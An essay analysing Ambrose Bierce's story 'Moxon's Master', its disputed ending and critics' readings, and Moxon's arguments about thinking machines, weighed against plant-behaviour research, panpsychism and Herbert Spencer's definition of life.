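# The argument over whether machines think in Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master"

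## The story and its disputed ending

"Moxon's Master" is an American short story of 1899 in which an inventor named Moxon tells a sceptical friend that machines think. Later that night, the friend believes, Moxon dies in the grip of a chess-playing machine he built. Roughly half the story is argument, in which Moxon reasons from a dictionary's definition of "machine", the behaviour of plants and crystals, and the philosopher Herbert Spencer's definition of life, and the friend objects.

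Ambrose Bierce was an American journalist, satirist and Civil War veteran, best known for *The Devil's Dictionary* and for short tales of war and horror. He returned to San Francisco in 1876 and began writing for the city's *Examiner* in 1886, according to *The Letters of Ambrose Bierce* (1922).

The *Examiner* printed the story on 16 April 1899, according to BookBrainz's entry for *Moxon's Master*, apparently under the title "A Night at Moxon's". The evidence for that title is thin. It comes from Author Wars' catalogue entry *A Night at Moxon's*, which lists "Moxon's Master" as a variant from 1910, the year an edition of Bierce's collection *Can Such Things Be?* included the story. Franz Rottensteiner's *Who Was Really Moxon's Master?* (1988) and Daniel Canty's *The Meaning of "Moxon's Master"* (1996) both wrongly date the story to 1909.

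### What happens

"Moxon's Master" opens in mid-conversation, with the unnamed narrator, a friend of Moxon's, asking whether he believes that a machine thinks. Moxon eventually says that it does, "about the work that it is doing". He is talking about crystals when a thumping comes from his workshop next door, as if someone were pounding a table with an open hand. He hurries in, and the narrator hears a scuffle, hard breathing and a hoarse whisper of "Damn you!" Moxon returns with four parallel scratches on his left cheek and explains that a machine in there lost its temper, and the narrator asks whether trimming its nails might help.

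Moxon takes no notice and declares that all matter is alive and conscious. This is a form of panpsychism, the view that all matter has mind or feeling. When his friend asks who is in the workshop, Moxon says nobody. The friend jokes as he leaves that the machine should have "her gloves on" next time.

Out in the rain, the friend keeps returning to Moxon's last remark, that consciousness is "the creature of Rhythm", and talks himself into a kind of religious conversion. He goes back, lets himself into the house, knocks at the workshop door, gets no answer and opens it. Moxon is playing chess by the light of one candle against a squat figure with its back to the door. The friend takes the figure first for a man who cannot speak and then for an automaton. It shrugs as if irritated and strikes the table with its fist. Moxon calls checkmate and steps quickly behind his chair. A whirring of wheels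 grows louder, and the figure begins to shake, then springs across the table and takes him by the throat. The candle goes out. In a brief, blinding white light, the friend sees Moxon on the floor with his eyes protruding and, above him, a painted face with an expression of tranquil thought.

The friend wakes three days later in hospital. Haley, a metal worker and the only other person Moxon allowed into the workshop, is at his bedside. Haley says that he carried the friend out of the burning house, that lightning probably started the fire, and that Moxon's funeral was the day before. The friend asks whether Haley also rescued the automaton that murdered its inventor. Haley is silent for a long time, then asks, "Do you know that?" The friend replies that he saw it done. In the last line, he adds that this was many years ago and that today he would answer "less confidently".

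Haley confirms nothing in this exchange, although summaries of the story sometimes have him confirming the friend's account. Moxon never claims that machines deserve the same treatment as men, though summaries sometimes attribute this view to him.

### What a reader of 1899 knew about such machines

Chess-playing automata were an old and discredited idea by then. Wolfgang von Kempelen built the most famous one, the Turk, and first showed it at the Austrian court in 1770. A life-sized figure in a turban and Ottoman robes sat behind a cabinet with a chessboard on top. Before each game, Kempelen opened the cabinet's doors so that spectators could look through the clockwork, and the Turk then beat most of its opponents. The publisher Library of America explains in its notes to the story that an adult chess master of ordinary size was hidden inside. He slid about on a rolling seat while the doors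 were open, followed the game using magnets in the pieces, and worked the figure's arm through a linkage that copied the movements of his own. The Turk burned in 1854, and three years later the son of its last owner published a full explanation, so a reader of the *Examiner* who had heard of chess automata could have known how the Turk worked.

Edgar Allan Poe had tried to expose the automaton earlier, after watching it perform in Richmond, Virginia, in 1835, when Johann Mälzel owned it. In his essay "Maelzel's Chess-Player", Poe correctly concluded that a man was hidden inside, but some of his reasoning was bad. He argued that the automaton sometimes lost, whereas a pure machine "would always win". Library of America calls this overconfidence in machines that run on logic. Poe assumed that any mechanical method of playing chess would have to be perfect, but a machine can follow a mediocre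 rule exactly and lose. The essay was famous, and it matters for Bierce's story because Moxon's player is checkmated, which by Poe's test shows that there is a man in the box.

Charles Babbage, the English designer of calculating engines, lost two games to the Turk and was sure it was a hoax, but he began to wonder whether a genuine one was possible. In his 1864 autobiography, he wrote that game-playing machinery was bound to come, and late in life he sketched an automaton to play noughts and crosses.

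By the time Bierce wrote, there were also machines that did a small part of reasoning with nobody inside. The English economist William Stanley Jevons had built one with a keyboard like a piano's. The user keyed in the premises, and the machine displayed the combinations of terms consistent with them. Allan Marquand built another in America. These devices led the American logician C. S. Peirce to ask, in his 1887 article "Logical Machines", how much of the business of thinking a machine could do and how much it must leave to a living mind. He allowed that a machine could carry out deductions, but he thought it lacked originality, because it could not find its own problems and could do only the kind of work it was designed for. Moxon claims much more than Peirce would have granted, and the only machine seen in his house looks much more like the Turk than like Jevons's device.

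Bierce seems to have wanted the chess player to resemble the Turk. It wears a crimson fez and sits on what is "apparently a box". Its tunic reaches down to the seat, and the friend cannot see its legs or feet. Two or three times it inclines its head after a move, and each time Moxon shifts his king; the Turk also announced check by nodding. The player's arm moves slowly and uniformly, in a way the friend finds "somewhat theatrical". For a moment he wonders whether all Moxon's talk of conscious machines was "only a trick" to heighten the effect of a clever mechanism on someone who did not know its secret.

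Other details suggest that the chess player is a real machine, though less strongly than they first appear to. The whirring comes from the figure's body, but the Turk also made clockwork noises for show. The figure leaps almost too quickly for the eye to follow, but the witness is watching by the light of one candle. The scratches are on Moxon's left cheek, where the right hand of someone facing him would land, and the player uses its right hand. This links the player to the earlier scuffle but doesn't show whether it was a machine.

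### Three readings without a thinking machine

For most of the twentieth century, readers took the story as a plain tale of a robot that kills its maker. Everett F. Bleiler challenged this in "Who Was 'Moxon's Master'?", an essay in the journal *Extrapolation* in 1985. As Rottensteiner summarises it, Bleiler held that the automaton was a fake like the Turk and that the person inside was a woman, Moxon's mistress, who strangled him in a lovers' quarrel with the contraption's powerful mechanical hands. His main clues were the scratches and the joke about gloves. Canty notes in his own summary that etiquette manuals of the period told women to keep their gloves on among strangers, a rule that lovers would have ignored. Although Bierce never mentions a drink, Bleiler also supposed that the friend was drunk by the time he returned, which would explain both his raptures in the rain and his unreliability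 as a witness.

Rottensteiner agreed that the automaton was a fake but rejected the theory that a woman was involved. He argued that the hints of a woman are so obvious that Bierce must have planted them to mislead readers. He proposed Haley instead. On this reading, Moxon and Haley were lovers, Moxon's speeches about plants and crystals were a veiled courtship of the young visitor, and Haley killed Moxon out of jealousy and then set the fire to destroy the evidence. The courtship is hard to find in the text, but Rottensteiner's case for Haley does not depend on it. He conceded in a footnote that the quarrel could equally have been between a master and a displaced pupil. The stronger part of his case is that it needs no character Bierce doesn't mention and explains what Haley was doing at an isolated house in the middle of a storm.

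Bleiler's reply, *More on "Moxon's Master"* (1988), challenged the weakest point in the case against Haley. It questioned whether a man who had just committed murder in a frenzy would rescue the only witness and then sit by his bed waiting to be accused. Rottensteiner answered, directly after the reply, that suspicion would have fallen on Haley if Moxon and his visitor had both died, while a living visitor could testify that a machine had done it. This explanation is ingenious and fits Haley's odd question at the bedside, which sounds like an attempt to find out how much the visitor knows. But it also requires Haley to have calculated very coolly in a burning room. Bleiler saw no problem with Haley's arrival, since Bierce does not say where he lived and it could have been next door.

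The two also disagreed about the title. Bleiler thought "master" was an ironic word for a mistress. Rottensteiner took it to mean a master craftsman, and so Haley, but Bleiler thought a purist like Bierce would never have used the word that way. If the *Examiner* did print the story as "A Night at Moxon's", its first readers didn't see the word "master" in the title. Moxon is the only person anyone in the story calls a master, when the friend decides, out in the rain, that he has found his "master and guide".

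Eight years later, Canty agreed that Haley was inside the figure but denied that there was a murder. In his account, Moxon believed in panpsychism and arranged a rigged chess game, ending in a mock strangling, to win over a stubborn friend who knew little about chess. Lightning then hit the house and actually killed Moxon. This reading fits the friend's own suspicion of a trick and explains the arm's theatrical movement. Canty also read the lightning as a judgement, with Bierce siding with God and man against the machine, but this goes beyond the text. Moxon never mentions God or the soul in his argument, and Haley offers the lightning only as his "own notion".

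Bleiler's *Remastering Moxon* (1997) corrected some of Canty's details (the figure wears a fez, not a turban, and Haley is a skilled metal worker, not a blacksmith) and raised two objections to the hoax theory. The first is that a man can open his mouth and put out his tongue at will, but cannot make his eyes protrude. The second is that a show in total darkness is pointless because the audience cannot see it. The first objection is hard to answer. The second is weaker than Bleiler made it seem, since the friend saw the hands close on Moxon's throat before the candle fell. Bleiler did not mention a further difficulty, which is that Moxon would have to know his audience had arrived, and the friend is sure Moxon never noticed him in the doorway. But the friend had knocked loudly several times, so Canty could answer that Moxon was only pretending not to notice him.

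Library of America doubts these readings. Its notes say they have not gained much traction and allow, at most, that Bierce left Haley's part in the affair deliberately ambiguous. The notes also quote a parody by the science fiction writer Damon Knight, which blames Moxon's brother's dentist. Knight argues that Bierce's failure to mention the brother is itself sinister, that the brother must have had a dentist, and that dentists of the time used ether and chloroform, both of which Knight believed to be flammable. "The case is open and shut," he writes. The parody works against Bleiler's reading, which relies on a mistress and drinks that Bierce never mentions. It is less effective against the simpler suspicion that the figure in a fez, seated on a box, had somebody inside it, because that suspicion is based on details in the story.

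Neither critic in the original quarrel claimed to be certain. Bleiler wrote that he was not completely sure how to interpret the story and that Bierce had plainly intended this uncertainty. Rottensteiner thought the fire was meant to make the ambiguity impossible to resolve, since it burned the one object anyone could have opened and inspected.

Even if the machine had survived, Moxon's friend could not have settled whether machines think by inspecting it. Finding Haley or a mistress inside would have shown that this chess player was a fraud, but Moxon's claim is about machines in general, and one fraud does not refute it. The exposure of the Turk, likewise, did not show that Babbage's genuine automaton was impossible. Finding nothing but wheels would not have proved Moxon right either. When the friend hears the whirring, he first thinks of a mechanism that has slipped its control, as when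 a pawl jumps from the teeth of a ratchet-wheel, and a runaway machine can kill a man without thinking. The chess player's look of profound thought was painted on, and its shrug and blow on the table might have been either temper or gestures that an inventor built in to impress visitors.

Critics disagree even about whether Moxon is sincere. Canty thinks he truly believes what he says, while Bleiler thinks he was amusing himself at a solemn young man's expense. But the soundness of the argument he makes by the fire doesn't depend on his sincerity, or on who or what was waiting in the next room.

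## Moxon's case from definitions, plants and crystals

### A word in the dictionary

When asked whether a machine thinks, Moxon asks what a machine is. In the Standard Ebooks text, he quotes a popular dictionary, which defines a machine as any "instrument or organization" that applies power effectively or produces "a desired effect". Moxon reasons that a man fits this definition and thinks, "or thinks he thinks", so some machines think.

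The reasoning is valid but proves very little, because the only machines it shows to be thinking are human beings, and nobody had doubted that they think. The friend sees this at once and calls it evasion, since by "machine" he means something that man "has made and controls". Moxon has also picked a convenient definition, and he admits that there are others. The 1913 Webster's, which the GNU Collaborative International Dictionary of English reproduces, defines a machine as a construction of moving parts, such as wheels, levers and cams, that receives force and passes it on to do mechanical work such as weaving. Anyone using that definition would have to argue that a man is a machine before drawing conclusions from it. Moxon's definition covers a man without further argument, but it also covers a spade and a regiment, and the fact that one member of such a varied class thinks is no reason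 to expect that the others do.

The phrase "a desired effect" also leaves out who desires the effect. A loom produces what the weaver desires, whereas a man produces effects that he desires himself. The two friends are arguing over a question very close to whether a loom could have such desires.

Moxon does gain something from the exchange. If a man is a kind of machine, then being a machine cannot by itself rule out thinking, and anyone who denies that looms think has to name something a man has and a loom lacks. The friend instead defines a machine by who made it and who controls it, and neither fact settles whether it thinks. Moxon challenges only the part about control ("When it does not control him"), then apologises and answers directly that a machine thinks about the work it is doing. The claim is modest in that a loom need only think about weaving, but Moxon applies it to all the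 ordinary machines of his day.

### A vine, a root and no brain

The friend now objects that a machine, unlike a man, has no brain, and asks what it thinks with. Moxon asks in return what a plant thinks with. If plants think without brains, then thinking does not require a brain, and the lack of one no longer counts against machines. This argument depends on whether plants do think, and Moxon's only evidence is how they behave. He suggests that his friend might infer their convictions "from their acts".

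Moxon says he planted a climbing vine in the open and, when it had barely broken the surface, set a stake a yard away. The vine grew toward the stake. When it had almost arrived, he moved the stake a few feet, and the vine turned at a sharp angle to follow. After several rounds of this, the vine stopped following the stake, "as if discouraged", and climbed a small tree farther off. He also repeats an unnamed horticulturist's story about a eucalyptus root that was growing along an old drain pipe and came to a gap where builders had removed a section to make way for a stone wall. The root grew along the wall to a hole left by a fallen stone, went through, came back along the other side and entered the pipe again.

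Stories of this kind were at least fifty years old. Gustav Fechner, the German physicist who founded the experimental measurement of sensation, published a book on the mental life of plants in 1848. In it, as Parovel (2026) recounts in *G. T. Fechner (1848)*, he described a jasmine growing under a table with several holes in it. The stem grew toward the nearest hole, and when someone moved the table, it changed direction and reached the light through other holes. Fechner also had a more direct answer to the friend's objection. He argued that a violin needs strings but a flute makes music without them, so a plant might feel without nerves. We know that a flute makes music because we can hear it, but whether plants feel is in dispute, so the comparison shows only that feeling without nerves is conceivable.

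Charles Darwin had explained much of what vines do without supposing that they think. *The Movement and Habits of Climbing Plants*, his essay first published in 1865, reported that the young shoots of climbers move round in circles as they grow. Darwin compared the motion to that of a stem growing faster on one side, with the fast-growing side creeping slowly round it. In hot weather, a hop shoot took about two hours and eight minutes for each turn. When a shoot meets a support, the part touching it stops while the free end carries on round, bringing higher and higher points into contact until the shoot has wound itself on. A *Ceropegia* on Darwin's study table swept a circle more than five feet across, and a shoot with that reach will hit many stakes without detecting them in advance.

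Blind sweeping doesn't fully explain Moxon's story, because his vine was barely out of the ground and seemed to aim at the stake. Some climbing plants may detect a stake before they climb it. Guerra, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *When two become one*, grew 52 pea plants in separate chambers, photographed them every three minutes and compared four groups of 13. In the first group, a wooden pole stood in the sand 10 to 12 centimetres from each plant, and all 13 plants grasped it. In the second, the pole was held above the sand, out of the roots' reach. Only 3 of the 13 plants found it, and the other 10 fell over. The third group had a short stub buried in the sand with nothing above it to climb, yet 8 of the 13 plants still grew towards that side before they fell. The roots therefore seem to provide much of the information about where a pole is, perhaps by touching it or by picking up chemical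 traces.

The last group had a buried stub on one side of the pot and a raised pole on the other. Eight plants went towards the raised pole, three towards the stub and two towards neither. Guerra and colleagues interpret this as "perceptual completion", the process by which an animal perceives a partly hidden object as whole. The result is weak evidence for such a strong term. If the eleven plants that went to one side or the other had done so at random, at least eight would have gone towards the raised pole about one time in nine.

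Another experiment from the same laboratory shows how easily people can read a mind into a movement. In *Asymmetrical distribution of supports affect pea plants movement and shape*, Guerra, Castiello and colleagues (2025) placed four stakes around each of 12 pea plants, three on one side and one on the other. Nine plants went to the side with three stakes, which is what we would expect by chance, because that side had three quarters of the stakes and three plants went to each of the four stake positions. The experimenters took the result as a sign that peas can tell more from fewer, but it is no evidence of that. The plants did grow shorter tendrils than others with two stakes on each side, so the arrangement may have affected them somehow.

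In *Temporal dynamics of plant movement under task constraints*, Guerra, Simonetti and colleagues (2026) found that 40 pea plants took longer to reach poles that were farther away or thicker. Moxon, by contrast, had one vine, no plants to compare it with, and a stake about eight times as far away as the peas' poles. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that even in the laboratory it is unclear how a plant without a nervous system adjusts its approach to a pole, but this gap in the explanation is not evidence that the plant thinks.

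The eucalyptus root is easier to explain. In *The Power of Movement in Plants* (1880), written with his son Francis, Darwin described three responses in seedling roots that could explain most of the horticulturist's story. The tip bends away from anything hard that presses on one side of it, so a root that hits a wall will grow along it. A few millimetres behind the tip, the root bends towards whatever touches it, which turns it sharply round an edge such as the rim of a hole. The tip also bends towards moisture, which could lead it to a damp drain on the far side of the wall. A tree also has many root tips, and a horticulturist describing the one that got through has no reason to mention those that didn't.

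Moxon could still have quoted the Darwins in his favour, since they wrote at the end of the same book that the root tip "acts like the brain of one of the lower animals". Pecere (2026), in *Plant cognition after Darwin*, notes that they also stated plainly that plants have no nerves, and describes Darwin as agnostic about how minds began. The German botanist Julius Sachs rejected the comparison in 1882 and blamed it on unskilful experiments, according to *Laboratory science versus country-house experiments*, a study of the dispute. Today's advocates of plant intelligence still cite Darwin, although one of their replies to critics, *Don’t jump the gun quite yet* (2024), concedes that appealing to authority is a fallacy.

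Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020), in *Debunking a myth*, set out the botanists' case against plant consciousness, by which they mean any experience, however faint. They accept that plants pursue goals in the sense that evolution has equipped them to grow towards useful things, but point out that unconscious processes do this too. They want to see an organism reach a goal with no trail of stimuli to follow, as some spiders can. In one experiment, each spider looked down from a tall cylinder at prey sealed in clear plastic to block its scent. The spider then had to climb down, lose sight of the prey and choose between two roundabout paths. Spiders usually chose the right path two to four times as often as the wrong one. No experiment has yet shown a plant doing anything similar.

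Mallatt and colleagues' closest parallel to the eucalyptus root is a study of amoebas and cancer cells finding their way through mazes. The cells break down an attractive chemical around them and move towards where more of it is left, which takes them round corners without any plan. They also doubt that the root tip could work as a brain. The cells in the supposed command centre are immature, and in maize, growth pushes all of them out of that zone roughly every 4.7 hours, which leaves no time for stable networks to form.

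None of this proves that plants feel nothing, because the criteria come from animals. Lincoln Taiz, one of the paper's five authors, had argued similarly in an earlier article with colleagues, and Pecere records that two advocates of plant intelligence, Paco Calvo and Anthony Trewavas, called that reasoning circular. But Moxon's examples don't prove that plants think, as he says they do, because simpler processes could produce the same movements. He also treats consciousness and thinking as the same thing. Trewavas defines plant intelligence as growth and development that vary adaptively during an individual's life. Moxon's vine was intelligent by that definition, but only in the way that a man is a machine by the dictionary's definition. Nick (2021) applied Alan Turing's warning about definitions to this dispute in *Intelligence without neurons*.

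### Crystals, soldiers and geese

The friend replies that even if plants think, machines are made of metal or dead wood, and he asks whether minerals think too. This partly misses the purpose of the plant example, which was to show that thought doesn't require a brain. It can show that even though plants aren't machines. But the friend is right that Moxon has much left to prove, since a loom may lack both a brain and whatever a plant uses instead.

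Moxon answers that crystals form through "intelligent cooperation". His friend says only that he does not explain crystals, and Moxon takes this to mean that he cannot without admitting the intelligence he wants to deny. When soldiers form lines or hollow squares, Moxon says, people call it reason, and when geese fly in a V they call it instinct. But his friend has no word for it when the atoms of a mineral in solution arrange themselves into perfect shapes, or when frozen moisture forms snowflakes.

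Moxon treats two claims as one, that order needs explaining and that order shows intelligence. The first is true, and by 1899 mineralogists had been working on the explanation for more than a century. René Just Haüy had argued in the 1780s that crystals get their flat faces and constant angles from the stacking of tiny identical units. If the units are alike and attract one another, they can settle into a repeating pattern without any unit having information about the whole pattern. The friend's failure to offer an explanation shows at most that he knew little about crystals.

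The comparison with soldiers doesn't help Moxon either. People attribute reason to soldiers forming a square because they know about officers, orders and drill, and know from experience what following an order is like. They don't infer it from the shape, since a square of fence posts might look much the same from above.

Moxon is right that calling the geese's formation "instinct" names it without explaining it. But "intelligent cooperation", his term for what crystals do, is also only a name. The way water molecules bond to one another explains why snowflakes have six arms and not five, and "intelligent cooperation" doesn't.

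Crystals are also weaker evidence than the vine. The vine changed direction when Moxon moved the stake, and that kind of flexibility is one of the better reasons to suspect a mind behind a movement, whereas common salt keeps forming cubes. Even if crystals could think, it would not follow that machines do. If iron atoms cooperate to form crystals, any thoughts they have are presumably about crystals. They had no part in designing a lathe, which gets its shape from a toolmaker.

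### If all matter feels

After the interruption from the workshop, Moxon tries to close this gap. He says that all matter is sentient and that every atom is "a living, feeling, conscious being". He adds that higher beings can influence the matter they work on. A machine absorbs some of its maker's intelligence and purpose, and more complex machines doing more complex work absorb more.

Panpsychism was a minority opinion in 1899, but well-known people held it. George Henry Lewes, probably the "Lewes" whom the friend quotes to himself in the rain, had introduced the word into English twenty years earlier. The German zoologist Ernst Haeckel wrote of "atom-souls" in *The Riddle of the Universe*, published the same year as Bierce's story. According to Pecere, the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond dismissed Haeckel's animated atoms as false philosophy. The English novelist Samuel Butler urged his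 readers to think of every atom as able to feel and remember, though "in a humble way".

The mathematician W. K. Clifford reached a similar view by arguing from continuity. Moxon needs a version of this argument in which no sharp line separates men, plants, minerals and machines, so thought cannot be limited to some of them. Clifford began with human beings and worked down through cats to amoebas, and he found no point at which consciousness could have first appeared. Because living matter had itself come from lifeless matter by continuous steps, he could not stop at living things. He concluded that some mental fact accompanies every motion of matter.

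A gradual change can still end in a real difference, as dusk ends in night. Clifford answered that consciousness is too unlike anything physical to have developed by degrees from physical facts. Anyone who thinks it could have can accept all of evolution without attributing feeling to atoms. Clifford was also more careful than Moxon, holding that a molecule has no mind, only a scrap of what he called mind-stuff, and that these scraps amount to human thought only when matter takes the complex form of a brain. This brings back the friend's objection that a machine has no brain.

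If all matter feels, machines don't seem to be a special case, since the coals in Moxon's grate and the poker would feel too. Moxon claimed that a machine thinks about its work, and a collection of feeling atoms doesn't amount to that. William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, illustrated the difficulty by imagining twelve men who are each given one word of a sentence. However hard each man thinks about his own word, nobody is thinking the whole sentence. Similarly, every atom of a loom might feel something without any thought of weaving.

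Moxon uses the idea of absorption to explain what makes machines special. His friend had used the fact that men make machines to distinguish them from thinking things, but Moxon now makes it the reason they think. He offers no evidence for this, and it weakens his earlier examples. No one built the vine or the crystals, so any intelligence they have did not come from a maker, and they can't show that machines get theirs from one. He also confuses having a purpose with serving one, as a letter can convey its writer's thoughts without thinking them.

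Moxon's remarks about complexity suggest a better idea. Perhaps thinking depends on how a thing's parts are arranged, and the maker matters only because he arranges them. Then nothing has to pass from the inventor into the iron, and the atoms don't need to feel anything. Moxon doesn't develop this idea. Even if he had, he would still have needed to explain which arrangements produce thought and why a loom's is one of them.

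Butler had made many of the same arguments in *The Book of the Machines*, part of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). It is presented as a treatise by a writer who wants his country to destroy its more advanced machines. The writer says a machine is only a "device", which makes an eggshell as much a machine as an eggcup. He describes a plant that closes on a fly but ignores a raindrop or a piece of stick, and he questions whether its lack of eyes, ears and brains shows that it doesn't know what it is doing. He also describes a potato in a dark cellar sending its shoots towards the window. He suggests that a steam engine may have "a kind of consciousness", and asks, "Who can draw the line?"

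The broad definition, the brainless plants and the extension to engines all reappear in Moxon's talk, and Butler's writer also mentions "crystalline action" in passing. Bierce may well have read Butler, but there is no proof that he borrowed from him. Both men could have taken their examples from the science and philosophy of the time.

Butler's writer makes a stronger argument than Moxon does, one that does not depend on plants and crystals being conscious. If many actions that people call mechanical contain some consciousness, the higher machines may already have the beginnings of it. If plants and crystals have none, then human beings descend from things that were not conscious, and conscious machines might one day descend from machines that are not. Moxon relies entirely on the first possibility. But the second supports only a prediction. Butler's writer says that he fears no machine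 then in existence, whereas Moxon claims that the machines around him already think.

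## Spencer's definition of life and the claim about rhythm

Moxon next argues that machines fit Herbert Spencer's definition of life, an argument that doesn't rely on feeling atoms or absorbed intelligence. Spencer was an English philosopher who tried to explain everything from nebulae to commerce by one theory of evolution. In the Standard Ebooks text, Moxon says he read the definition thirty years ago and has never thought of a word worth changing, adding or removing. As he quotes it, life is "a definite combination of heterogeneous changes, both simultaneous and successive", that happen "in correspondence with external coexistences and sequences". Moxon says all of this is true of a working machine, and that if a man is alive while he is active, so is a machine while it runs.

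Spencer came to the opposite conclusion in *The Principles of Biology*, where he names the steam-engine among the things his definition leaves out. The first edition (1864), the one Moxon would have known in about 1869, excludes it for the same reason as the revised edition of 1898.

### How Spencer built the definition

Spencer first reviews earlier definitions of life and shows that most of them also cover lifeless things. The German philosopher Schelling had called life a tendency to individuation, which would include crystallisation. A second writer's definition fits a decaying corpse, and a third's fits an electric battery. Spencer's own first attempt, "the co-ordination of actions", fits the Solar System.

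Spencer then looks for what digestion and reasoning share, since they are two kinds of life that seem to have almost nothing in common. Both consist of changes that follow one another, with several going on at once. The changes are heterogeneous, meaning that they differ in kind, unlike the movements of the sea, which are much alike. They are also combined, in that each depends on the others, whereas a volcano throws out stones, lava and smoke in no fixed order. Finally, the combination is definite. An animal's circulation cannot stop while its breathing carries on, whereas a glacier can stop moving and go on thawing.

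Spencer admits that none of these tests draws a sharp line by itself. A cloud changes in many different ways at once, and a glacier's changes are about as well combined as those of a very simple plant. He relies on all the tests together, and the steam-engine fails the test of heterogeneity because its changes, though numerous and quick, soon recur "in the same order and degree". He excludes watches for the same reason, and also growing crystals, which Moxon had offered as examples of intelligence a few minutes earlier in the story.

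Moxon could fairly answer that this is only a matter of degree. A heart repeats itself too, and a loom that follows punched cards can weave thousands of different rows before the pattern starts again. Instead, he says that the whole definition applies to a machine, as if Spencer had never raised the question.

He also gets the first word wrong, quoting "a" definite combination where Spencer settled on "the". Spencer uses "a" at one stage, then corrects it and insists on "the", in both 1864 and 1898. His reasons are that "a" allows for other definite combinations of the same sort, and that it draws attention to the changes rather than to how they combine. He points out that when an animal dies, many changes continue in its body, and only the definite combination has gone. The man quoting him could not think of a word to change, though Spencer had changed this one. Bierce may have been writing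 from memory.

The slip is small, but it weakens Moxon's argument if it affects it at all. "Life is a definite combination" might mean only that life is one such combination among several, as a violin is one stringed instrument among several. A machine could then fit the description without being alive. Moxon needs "the" to conclude that whatever fits the description is alive.

### The storm-glass and the chess machine

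Spencer thought the last part of the definition, correspondence, mattered most. He meant by it that changes inside a living thing fit events outside it. People tell a live animal from a dead one by prodding it to see whether it responds, and they expect the response to suit the situation. A spider rushes out when something shakes its web gently and stays in when the shaking is violent. Bread also responds to a fire, by turning brown, but browning doesn't benefit the bread. Spencer later shortens the definition to "the continuous adjustment of internal relations to external relations".

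He then tests correspondence on a storm-glass, a sealed glass of liquid in which crystals form and dissolve as the temperature changes. The crystals look like plants, vary in form, and respond to the weather, but Spencer says that the storm-glass only simulates life. He calls a change outside, such as a fall in temperature, A, and the change it causes in the storm-glass B. A then has a further effect outside, a, but nothing further happens in the storm-glass that relates to a. In Spencer's words, "a change produces a change, and there it ends", just as when the wind moves a straw.

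An outside change, A, causes a change, C, inside a living thing. While A leads to a second outside change, a, C leads to a second inside change, c, and these two later changes match in time, place or intensity. Spencer's example of a stag fits this scheme. A scent on the breeze (A) makes an impression on the stag (C). The scent means that a hunter is coming closer (a), and the impression sets the stag running (c). The stag is responding to the scent, but its flight makes sense only in relation to the hunter.

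A machine that could really play chess would do something similar. Suppose that Moxon moves his queen to a square from which, on his next move, it could take a pawn beside the machine's king and give checkmate. The queen's arrival is A and the threatened capture is a. C is the machine's registering of the queen's new position, and c is its pushing another pawn onto a square the queen would have to cross, one move before the queen could cross it. If the defence works, the capture never happens, but Spencer's definition allows for this because the outer events may be "actual or potential".

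The chess machine therefore passes a test that an ordinary steam-engine fails. A steam-engine's governor is its nearest equivalent to the machine's pawn move. The governor is a pair of spinning balls that rise as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. This protects the engine, unlike the browning of bread, which does not protect the bread. But the governor reacts to a speed that the engine has already reached, whereas the machine moves its pawn to prepare for a capture that has not happened yet.

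It is less clear whether the chess machine meets the whole definition. Spencer's stated reason for excluding the steam-engine is that it repeats the same cycle, which the chess machine would not do, since one game differs from another. In the 1864 edition, however, he adds that the actions in an organism are mechanical, chemical, thermal and electrical, with endless variety within each class, and a machine made of wheels would have little of this variety.

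A more serious difficulty is that Spencer connects correspondence with survival. He writes that life consists in producing these matching changes, and that producing them keeps the living thing alive. A stag that fails to run may die, but a chess machine that overlooks a threat only loses a game and can play another. The figure in Moxon's workshop has no answer to his last move, yet a minute or so later it leaps across the table. If the figure is a machine, its skill at chess has nothing to do with what keeps it going.

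Most of the machines Moxon has in mind do far worse than this, and one he describes would fail completely. He explains the scuffle next door by saying that he had left a machine "in action with nothing to act upon". Such a machine is in operation, which is all Moxon requires of a living machine, but its changes correspond to nothing outside it.

A machine could meet Spencer's definition in full without thinking. Spencer started from digestion and reasoning so that his definition would cover both, which means a thing can satisfy it without reasoning. In the 1898 edition he contrasts "the thinking man and the unthinking plant", so Spencer, whom Moxon calls the "deepest of thinkers", disagrees with Moxon about whether the vine thinks.

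The chess machine has a better claim than a plant. Spencer's examples of the highest correspondence include a navigator calculating his position at sea, and finding the reply to a threat is closer to navigation than to digestion. But Spencer separates the study of how creatures adjust their conduct to their surroundings from the study of sensations and ideas. He holds that consciousness is a radically different subject, and that a person can discover its laws only by examining his own mind. By this standard, an observer could learn about the machine's conduct from its moves, but not whether it had anything like the navigator's thoughts.

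### The rabbit and the dog

The friend raises a different objection, that Spencer's words define the phenomenon but give "no hint of its cause". Moxon replies that no definition can do more. He cites the English philosopher John Stuart Mill as saying that we know a cause only as the thing that comes before and an effect only as the thing that comes after. According to Library of America, the allusion is to Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843). Moxon adds that someone who had often seen a dog chasing a rabbit, and had never seen either animal otherwise, would think the rabbit was the cause of the dog.

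Bierce also made this joke under his own name. Berger (2001), in *Ambrose Bierce on Causality*, reproduces his satirical dictionary entry for "effect", which uses the rabbit to ridicule people who say that a cause generates its effect. The entry might be older or newer than the story, because Bierce (1911), in *The Devil's Dictionary*, says he began the work in a weekly paper in 1881 and continued it, with long gaps, until 1906. Either way, he gave Moxon one of his own jokes, which suggests that he did not mean everything Moxon says to sound foolish.

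Mill's account of causation was more careful than Moxon's summary of it. Mill held that a cause must be followed by its effect unconditionally, not just in every case observed so far. Night has always followed day, but he did not think that day causes night, because the sequence depends on the sun. By the same test, Moxon's rabbit does not cause the dog, since a dog can appear without a rabbit.

Moxon is right that a definition need not give a cause. A person can define thunder correctly without knowing what produces it. But Mill's theory gives a way of looking for causes rather than making them unknowable, and the friend could have used it. Every living thing whose origin anyone has observed came from another living thing, while machines come from workshops. This doesn't prove that a machine cannot be alive, but it is a reason to check whether two things that fit the same description are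 the same. Spencer does this when he distinguishes the storm-glass from the vegetation it resembles by asking how its changes come about.

### Spencer's second thoughts

By the time Bierce's story appeared, Spencer had accepted something like the friend's complaint. His revised edition, with a preface dated August 1898, contains a new chapter, "The Dynamic Element in Life", which he opens by admitting that his formula is "deficient in more ways than one". The *Examiner* printed the story eight months later. In it, Moxon remarks that Spencer may have altered the definition since he read it, "for anything I know". Bierce could have heard about the revision, but the remark would also be natural for a character who had not read the book for thirty years.

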